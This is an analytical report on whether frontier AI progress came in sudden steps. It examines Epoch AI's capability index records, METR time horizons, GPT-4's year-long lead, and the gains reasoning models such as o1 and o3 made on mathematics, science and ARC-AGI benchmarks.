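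The answer can also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that progress on the company's benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's published figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone can be read as showing a step at Claude Mythos Preview, but that this reading fails once internal models are included.

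### The record steps, one by one

Subtracting each record in Epoch AI's table from the next gives the size of every step.

| Record-setter | Release date | ECI | Rise | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
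| **o1-mini** | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | **6.6** | 84 |
| **o1** | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | **6.0** | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
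| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The steps at o1-mini and o1 together raised the record by 12.7 points, about 35% of the total rise since GPT-4, in about 15% of the time. None of the other 15 steps is larger than 3.2 points.

Long waits explain part of the steps at o1-mini and o1, because the record had stood for 84 days before o1-mini and 96 before o1. At the older pace of 6.4 points a year, those waits would account for only 1.5 and 1.7 points. Even at the reasoning models' pace of 14.2 points a year, they would account for 3.3 and 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the record by only 2.0 points after a 104-day wait.

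Luck could account for either step on its own. Given the interval for o1-mini, its step could be anywhere from 3 to 8 points, and if o1-preview had taken its place, the two steps would have been 5.8 and 6.9. Luck is a less likely explanation for the sum of the two steps, because the sum doesn't depend on the score of the model in the middle. If progress had been steady at 14.2 points a year, the record would have risen 7.0 points over those 180 days. It rose 5.7 points more than that, which is about two and a half times the typical error in the difference between two scores. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the two steps were chosen after the fact as the largest of 17.

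The largest recent candidate for a step change is too new to classify. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the record in late October 2026, ahead of two models on 166. Within three weeks, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was above 166, so the step is somewhat less than 8 points. Epoch's September trend line for reasoning models, extended to early November, reaches about 168, and its 90% prediction interval ends at about 174, so the new score is at the very edge of that interval.

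### Months, half-years and years

The record looks smoother when time is divided into longer intervals. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. A monthly chart therefore has many months without any gain, while a yearly chart averages out both the pauses and the steps and doesn't show individual records.

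| End of | Best score | Gain over six months | Gain over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| December 2023 | 126.2 | 0.0 | |
| June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| June 2025 | 147.5 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| December 2025 | 155.1 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| June 2026 | 162.5 | 7.4 | 15.0 |

When time is divided into half-years, the second half of 2024 is still exceptional. Its gain of 12.7 points is nearly twice the average gain of the next three half-years.

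For years that end in June, the gains are 3.8, 17.5 and 15.0 points. The steps at o1-mini and o1 fall in the middle year, but the last year has almost as large a gain with no step over 3.2 points. In yearly totals, the history looks like a change in slope in mid-2024, and the two steps are not visible.

The starting month matters too. If each year starts in January, six months away from the previous starting point, the same scores show gains of 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025. That looks like one exceptional year and then a slowdown.

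### Giving every day the same weight

A line fitted to a series of records uses one point per record, so it gives most weight to the periods in which records were frequent. GPT-4 held the record for 352 of the 1,183 days (30%) between its release and Claude Fable 5's, but it is only one of 18 points. The two daily series in Epoch AI's April 2026 study instead count every day equally.

The daily maximum holds each record until the next, so GPT-4 contributes 352 data points, one for each day it held the record. Release frequency still affects this series, even though it weights days equally, because a staircase of records lies below the trend it follows. If the trend rises 14 points a year and there is no scatter, a quarterly staircase is on average 1.75 points below the trend, and a monthly one is about 0.6 points below. If companies switched from quarterly to monthly releases, the daily maximum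 would therefore move about 1.2 points closer to the trend without any real acceleration.

The interpolated series avoids this problem by drawing straight lines between records. On a smooth trend without scatter, it matches the trend however often companies release models. In the real record, it turns the sudden step at o1-mini into a steep ramp, rising from 130.0 to 136.6 over the 84 days before the model came out. That is 0.08 points a day, or 29 points a year.

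The ramp starts on a day when no public model scored close to o1-mini. Interpolation is therefore better suited to questions about the pace of progress than to questions about whether it was sudden. It also doesn't correct for luck, which still increases with more frequent releases. Epoch's conclusions held in both daily series, so its finding of an acceleration isn't simply a result of the growing number of releases.

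### Where the window begins

The choice of starting date can change an estimated pace as much as the choice of models, as METR's time horizons show. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and calculated the doubling time of the record horizons over three windows.

| Models included | Old tasks: doubling time | New tasks: doubling time | New tasks: growth per year |
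|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

If horizons had doubled at a constant rate, all three windows would give about the same doubling time. Later windows give shorter doubling times when progress speeds up, but a window that happens to begin after a pause also gives a shorter one. Both effects seem to contribute here. On the new tasks, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, a version from that November has 3.6, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has 320. The horizon doubled every 151 days on average between the original GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Starting from the November 2023 version shortens this to 116 days, although the two GPT-4 versions have nearly identical horizons.

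The doubling time also depends on the tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lower early values and higher late ones make growth look faster, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. These figures rest on relatively few models. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, of which 11 were record-setters, and it kept its old estimates for the years before 2023.

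A growth rate is hard to use without the period it covers. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, gives a doubling time of three months for models from 2025 alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 together. METR's table gives almost the same figures for models since 2024 and since 2023, respectively, so the post seems to date each period a year too late. One commenter adds that the trend looks different at an 80% success rate, with a plateau after GPT-4, fast growth up to o3, and then a return to the older pace.

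METR later corrected its horizons because a penalty term in its curve-fitting had made every model's success curve too shallow, which raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. The correction, made on 3 March, cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less (METR, 2026). It has little effect on the trend, since cutting Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% would lengthen the 116-day doubling time to 122 days. It matters more when comparing neighbouring releases, because 20% is about a month of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates.

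Other choices change individual horizons more. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on the whole suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the roughly 85% of tasks that METR has kept private. The usual margin of error is a factor of two in each direction, which equals about three months of progress at the fastest rate and more than six at the slowest. In another note from January, METR (2026) therefore sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same point about short periods. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart and the newer one was clearly better. METR's data can show a trend over several years, but they are too noisy to show whether a particular release was a step.

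Newer estimates still fall within the range of the January figures. Poleg, who charts the record horizon among 26 METR models up to April 2026, lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days over the full series and 129 days since 2023. METR published another update with longer tasks in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that update's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

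## Was GPT-4 a jump?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on exams written for people and on the AI benchmarks of the time.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
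| HumanEval, 164 short Python programming problems | 48.1% | 67.0% |

The best-known result is from the bar exam, where OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, disputed the 90th-percentile figure, which seems to come from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking an exam they have failed. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test-takers.

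All three gaps are large, but a gap between two models doesn't show that the second was ahead of a trend. Large gaps between generations are also common. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements for both GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the benchmarks that mattered most when each came out.

### The gap in years of progress

In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 has an ECI of 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, in its version of June 2023, scores 113.0, and LLaMA-65B, which Meta released 18 days before GPT-4, scores 109.7. The intervals for both end below 118, so GPT-4 was clearly the better model. (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates a change in the index's statistical method to 4 November 2026, so newer copies may give slightly different scores.)

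The table converts GPT-4's lead into years, first at the rate of Epoch's trend line for models without reasoning, then at the faster rate of the reasoning models. The last row uses Epoch's extended December 2025 index, in which GPT-4 scores 125.8.

| Compared with | ECI | GPT-4's lead | Years at 6.4 points a year | Years at 14.2 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 109.7 | 16.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
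| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 113.0 | 13.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 118.2 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 118.6 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The slower pace exaggerates the lead because GPT-4's own high score flattens the trend line. Without GPT-4, the line rises 10.8 points a year, and at that rate the lead over the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 1.2 years rather than 2.1.

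The choice of predecessor matters about as much. GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 came out after GPT-4, so it never held the record. The March 2022 version of GPT-3.5 did, and GPT-4 came out a year later. GPT-4's lead of 1.1 years over that version is roughly what steady progress would produce in that time.

### A series that begins at the supposed jump

The standard ECI leaves out models released before 2023. Its only models older than GPT-4 are four versions of LLaMA, all from 24 February 2023. The record rose 16.5 points in the 18 days between LLaMA and GPT-4, but LLaMA-65B was not a frontier model, since GPT-3.5 had been available for a year and probably scored higher. Epoch therefore starts its trend at GPT-4, so there is no earlier trend to compare GPT-4 with.

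The published tests for breaks couldn't have found a step at GPT-4 either. A hinge fit allows no step, and the split fit allows one only between non-reasoning and reasoning models.

Older models are hard to add to the index because developers published few results on its benchmarks in 2021 and 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment, since scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about a model's capability. For the extended version, Epoch AI accepted older models with as few as three scores, though every model that set a record had at least four. The extension goes back only to December 2021 because Epoch AI had just two usable models from 2019 and 2020. For its April 2026 study, Epoch AI added only one older result, for GPT-3.5.

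The extended version has 13 models from before GPT-4, and four of them set records.

| Record-setter | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Rise | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 8 Dec 2021 | 104.0 | 82–110 | | |
| GLaM (Google) | 13 Dec 2021 | 109.0 | 89–116 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 28 Jan 2022 | 110.0 | 94–127 | 1.0 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 15 Mar 2022 | 118.6 | 104–122 | 8.6 | 46 |
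| **GPT-4 (OpenAI)** | 14 Mar 2023 | 125.8 | 115–133 | **7.2** | 364 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.6 | 118–131 | 0.8 | 352 |

In this series, GPT-3.5 raised the record more suddenly than GPT-4 did, by 8.6 points in 46 days compared with 7.2 points in a year. In Epoch's hinge fit, the record rises 8.3 points a year up to April 2024, so GPT-4's gain was slightly below the average pace of its period.

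This is weak evidence against a jump, because the intervals are so wide that GPT-3.5 could have scored as high as 122 and GPT-4 as low as 115. The four early records also all fall within 97 days, which is too short a period to establish a trend. Applying the AI Impacts formula to such a trend can be very misleading. Between Gopher and GPT-3.5, the record rose at a rate of 55 points a year. At that rate, GPT-4 arrived about ten months late and the record would have been around 173 in March 2023, but no model in Epoch's September 2026 data scores above 162.5.

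Better data may never exist. The extended index has no models from May 2022 to February 2023, the months leading up to GPT-4. Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG were never available to the public, so outside researchers can't run them on more benchmarks.

### What the time horizons add

METR's time horizons go back further, to GPT-2 in 2019. The figures below come from METR's original set of tasks, as Epoch AI reproduced them in late 2025.

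| Model | Release | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 14–59 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5–9.7 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 minutes | 9.5–34.4 minutes |

The best evidence for a jump is that GPT-4's horizon was nine times as long as GPT-3.5's, and their intervals are far apart. The horizon had only quadrupled in the 22 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

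The jump looks smaller over a longer period. A line of steady doubling from GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a doubling time of 213 days. It predicts a horizon of 1.3 minutes for March 2022, which puts GPT-3.5 more than seven months behind the line. For March 2023 it predicts 4.2 minutes, which puts GPT-4 two to three months ahead. The year between them therefore brought about ten months more progress than the line predicts, but most of that made up for the slow period before. GPT-4's small lead is also within the error of its horizon estimate, which could be off by a factor of two.

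The date of GPT-3.5 is also a problem. METR tested GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, six months after GPT-4. The table lists it under the date of the original GPT-3.5, and the time between it and GPT-4 depends entirely on that choice. METR's newer set of tasks also lowers GPT-4's horizon to 3.5 minutes. If GPT-3.5's horizon stays at 36 seconds, the gap shrinks from ninefold to about sixfold.

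### A year in the lead

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders from then to June 2026, and they led for a median of about seven weeks.

No other company matched GPT-4 in 2023. The best rival score was 121.1, for Anthropic's Claude Instant in August. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 114.7 in May. OpenAI improved little on GPT-4 at first. Its GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 scored 126.0, just below the original, and GPT-4o reached 128.8 in May 2024. Time horizons on METR's original tasks stalled in a similar way. A GPT-4 version from November 2023 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, but versions from January and April 2024 had 5.4 and 6.6, and Claude 3 Opus had 6.4. The first large gain came with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

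The exact length of the lead means little, because Epoch ranks models by their central estimates and counts any increase as a change of leader. The lead would have ended months earlier if GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.3 points more, and would have lasted longer if a new leader had to be better by a statistically significant margin.

A year-long lead may also have been normal for the period. In Epoch's extended index, GPT-3.5 led for 364 days, 12 more than GPT-4. Epoch still thinks it unlikely that any model from before 2023 led for so long, though it bases this on provisional and uncertain scores. The Decoder describes GPT-4 as "a genuine outlier at launch" but adds that competition has since become much fiercer. A long lead can come from an exceptional model or from a shortage of competitors, and its length does not show which.

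### Did the trend catch up with GPT-4?

If GPT-4 was an outlier, later models should fall on a line that starts well below it and reaches its level after some time. The nine later non-reasoning models that set records fit this description. All are within a point of a line that rises 10.8 points a year, and extending that line back to March 2023 gives a score of 116, ten points below GPT-4. GPT-4 would then have been about eleven months early, since the line reaches its score in mid-February 2024, two weeks before Claude 3 Opus came out.

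The fit is impressive, but it depends on extending the line back almost a year before its first point. Extended another year back, to March 2022, the line gives about 105, and GPT-3.5 scored 13 points higher. Two consecutive record-setters that far above the line are better explained by slower progress in 2022 and 2023 than by two outliers. From GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, the record in the extended index rose only about 4 points a year. GPT-4 was 3 points above a straight line between those two models, which is small compared with the width of GPT-4's interval.

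Part of GPT-4's high score may also be luck. OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 121.9 on the ECI, 4.3 points below the original, and the two intervals overlap. The update may have been weaker, or the benchmarks may have overstated the original's ability. If the June version had set the record instead of the original, the record would have risen 6.4 points a year between it and Claude 3 Opus, with no plateau.

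### Step, outlier or thin record

The case for a step change rests mostly on the comparison with GPT-3.5, and METR's ninefold difference is hard to dismiss as noise. A large difference between the public models is not surprising, since OpenAI trained GPT-4 with roughly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch's estimates, and tested it for months before release. But a step change also requires later models to stay above the earlier trend line, and nobody has a good estimate of that line. The METR data, which cover the longest period, put GPT-4 less than three months ahead of a trend line that also passes through Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

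The outlier reading fits the scores after GPT-4 better than those before it. If GPT-4 was ahead of the trend, we would expect its long lead, the tiny improvement by Claude 3 Opus and the steady climb through 2024. But GPT-3.5's score also looks too high for the 2024 trend. A mild version is still plausible, in which GPT-4 came a few months early and luck added a few points to its score.

The largest version of the jump, from LLaMA-65B to GPT-4 in the standard ECI, comes from missing scores and disappears when GPT-3.5 is added. GPT-4 still beat GPT-3.5 on every measure here, but the missing scores make it unclear how much of that improvement was sudden. GPT-3.5's score of March 2022 is the only point in the extended index that could show this, and an error of a few points in it would make a year of ordinary progress look like a step or a stall.

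## Did the first reasoning models break the trend in mathematics and abstraction tests?

The arrival of reasoning models is better documented than that of GPT-4, because researchers ran the models from just before and just after it on the same tests. The step of about 4.7 points on the ECI in September 2024 averages over very uneven changes. Scores on some tests went from almost zero to near the maximum within months, while on others the new models did no better than the old ones.

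### What changed with o1

A language model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Before o1, a model given a hard mathematics problem usually went almost straight to a solution, and an early mistake tended to spoil the rest. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company attributes o1's gains to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI did not publish the recipe, but training of this kind generally goes as follows:

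1. The developer gives the model a problem with a known answer.
2. The model writes out several attempts, each with its full reasoning.
3. A program checks the final answers.
4. The developer adjusts the model so that reasoning like that in the successful attempts becomes more likely, and moves on to the next problem.

The method needs a model that is already right some of the time, because if every long chain of reasoning goes wrong somewhere, there is no success to reinforce. According to OpenAI, this is how o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first fails.

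The way people use the model changed too, because a model that has learned to reason at length does better with more computation on each question, which the developer or user pays for. OpenAI charted o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam against the computation used for reinforcement learning and for answering. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain required multiplying the computation. Progress inside OpenAI may therefore have been gradual, even if the public saw only a few points on those curves.

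### Competition mathematics

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school students in the United States. MATH is an older collection of competition problems. GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts can mostly answer but non-experts can't, even with a search engine. OpenAI published these scores on 12 September 2024.

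| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one answer per question | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one answer | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, one answer | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

Customers could use o1-preview that day but had to wait until December for o1.

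The AIME gain is very large on either row. OpenAI raised o1's score further, to 93%, by drawing 1,000 answers to each question and using a trained scoring program to pick one. Taking the most common of 64 answers added 9 points for o1 and 12 for o1-preview but only 4 for GPT-4o, which was right too rarely for the correct answer to be the most common one.

OpenAI announced o3, its next reasoning model, on 20 December. Simon Willison, a software developer who took notes during the livestream, recorded an AIME 2024 score of 96.7%, compared with 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1-preview. The two older figures are the 64-answer scores from September. A score of 96.7% equals 14.5 questions out of 15, so the exam could measure almost no further progress.

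A comparison with GPT-4o alone can't show a break in a trend. Epoch AI has a longer record on a similar set of questions, the OTIS Mock AIME. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes fairly slow progress on those questions among models without reasoning, and far higher scores for reasoning models. This is good evidence of a step change from a source outside OpenAI.

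MATH had less room for a break in the trend because, as OpenAI noted, recent frontier models did so well on it that it no longer distinguished between them. To leave more room for scores to differ, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 hardest questions in the test set. The GPT-4o versions of May and August 2024 scored about 49% on it. Reasoning models took the lead there as well, with Epoch AI listing o3-mini, released in January 2025, as the best model.

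### Graduate-level science questions

GPQA Diamond has the best record of scores from before the reasoning models, because Epoch AI has tested dozens of models on it. GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) scored 31%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% a year later, a gain of about 22 points a year. The table extrapolates that rate to later releases.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Score | Line from 2023–24 |
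|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | Yes | 60–62% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24 Sep 2024 | No | 57% | 60% |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | Yes | 76–77% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | No | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | Yes | 84% | 71% |
| Grok 4 | 9 Jul 2025 | Yes | 87% | 78% |

The September models were roughly on the old trend. o1 broke it in December, scoring 11 or 12 points above the trend, which is about six months of progress. GPT-4.5 then scored almost exactly on the trend without long reasoning. After o1, the record rose by about ten points in under seven months, a little more slowly than before, but because scores can't exceed 100%, we can't tell from them whether the underlying pace had changed.

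Epoch AI's run of o1-preview scored 50% on GPQA, while OpenAI reported 73%. The gap is unusually large, since Epoch AI has found that developers' GPQA scores usually agree closely with independent runs. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its API, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out why the scores differ. If OpenAI's figure is right, the step on GPQA came in September and was larger than the table suggests.

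### FrontierMath and the missing 15 points

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Most would take a specialist hours to solve, and a program can check each answer. The scores below are for the main set, which excludes the hardest tier. Where Epoch ran a model several times, the table shows its best score.

| Model | Release | Score in Epoch's tests |
|---|---|---|
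| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 2% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 9% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 11% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 10% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25% |

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that every model then on offer scored below 2% and that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*). That would have been a twelvefold jump. Epoch tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

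Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, far more computation, or an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the 290 Epoch used. Epoch also limited each model to one tenth of the tokens per problem that it has allowed since November 2025. The gap could exist even if Epoch didn't test a weaker model. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, pointed out that the o3 announcement contained two scores, 10% or less and 25% or more. Epoch's result agrees with the lower one.

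The same thing happened with o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* also points out that OpenAI's o3-mini figures were, oddly, very similar for the hardest problems in the main set and for the whole set. In Epoch's tests, success varied with difficulty.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath questions, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the questions, but it is another reason to prefer Epoch's figures.

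On those figures, the jump from 2% to 9% came with o1, which OpenAI had released three days before Chen spoke, and the released o3 did not score measurably higher. The error on scores of this size is about 2 points either way. From o1 to GPT-5, the record rose 16 points in under eight months, or 25 points a year. The test had no visible trend before o1 because its problems were too hard for earlier models to show any progress.

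Scores since then aren't directly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% in November 2025 under the larger token limit, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records a correction in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the 2024 and 2025 models may therefore have lost points on questions that had no correct answer.

### ARC-AGI-1: from 5% to 88%

ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles, is the clearest candidate for a jump on any single test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but language models did poorly on them for years. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

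In December 2024, ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, ran a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. The released o3 took the same test in April 2025.

| Model | Setting | Score | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3 preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3 | Low reasoning | 41% | – |
| Released o3 | Medium reasoning | 53% | – |

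ARC Prize called the preview's result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". The preview used about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings, but the more expensive setting made about 170 times as many attempts and scored 12 points higher.

The cost figures are estimates at retail prices and have changed a lot. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that ARC Prize first estimated the cheaper setting at $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. For the expensive setting, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports a revision in spring 2025 from around $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000. The present figure of $4,560 dates from December 2025, when ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

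The released o3 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, added image input and given it less computation per answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the test's public training puzzles, but said it had not trained the released model directly on them. At medium reasoning, the released o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. At high reasoning it answered only 37 and got 82% of those right. These were mostly easy puzzles, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

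The released o3's 53% is still ten times GPT-4o's score. ARC Prize puts the ceiling for ordinary reasoning systems, which write a single chain of thought, at around 30%. The rise from GPT-4o to the released o3 therefore had at least one intermediate step, and most of the preview's lead over the released model came from a setting that OpenAI never sold.

The size of the jump also depends on what counts as the previous record. Language models had gained 5 points in four years. By the AI Impacts formula, the 75.7% from the preview's cheaper run was about 56 years ahead of that trend, but almost any later success looks decades early when the earlier trend is nearly flat. Simple programs that search through possible rules could reach up to 50% years before, and by December 2024 a combination of cheap entries to ARC Prize's contest could score 81% on another private set. The preview's cheaper run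 was therefore a large gain for language models, but it scored below the best that other software could do.

### Where little changed

OpenAI's own results already showed that the gain was much smaller on some tests than on others. On MMLU, which relies heavily on recalled facts, o1 made 23% fewer errors than GPT-4o, compared with 87% fewer on MATH. The gain also varied within GPQA Diamond, where o1 cut errors by 82% in physics, 41% in chemistry and 20% in biology. Physics questions probably reward long calculation more, while biology questions more often depend on knowing a fact.

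OpenAI also asked people to compare anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Epoch AI found almost no advantage for reasoning models on a creative fiction benchmark or on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

On SimpleBench, a test of common sense, the record rose from 28% in June 2024 to 42% with o1-preview in September. This is weak evidence of a break, because a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41% without long reasoning 40 days later, and the full o1 scored only 37% to 40%. On the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which uses pictures of simple physical scenes, o1 scored 37% and GPT-4o 40%. Scores did not rise until April 2025, when o3 reached 52% and o4-mini 58%.

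These tests are the exceptions. When Epoch compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, about 10% of benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. But benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with clear answers, so the share of real work that was unaffected is probably higher than 10%.

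Checkable answers help both in training and at answer time. In training, a program can mark millions of attempts at a mathematics problem, but nobody has a comparable way to mark short stories, so the training signal for them is weak or missing. At answer time, a developer can sample 64 answers to an AIME question and keep the most common one, because all correct answers are the same number. This doesn't work for stories, because no two good ones are the same.

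Ease of checking doesn't explain everything. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model praised for its writing. Puzzles that are easy to mark can also be too hard for reasoning models. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but with rules that combine more steps. The released version of o3 scored 1.9% at low reasoning effort and 2.9% at medium, costing $1.22 and $2.52 per puzzle.

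### Rival explanations

Reinforcement learning, more computation at answer time, better training data and higher spending could each have produced a break in 2024, and all of them grew within the same few months. The best way to separate their effects is to change one factor in an older model and measure how much of the gain that reproduces.

The table gives Epoch's GPQA Diamond scores for models that have a close relative with reasoning training.

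| Older model | Score | Relative with reasoning training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 48% | o1 | 76–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 55% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three settings | 66%, 77%, 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 57% | DeepSeek-R1 | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56% |
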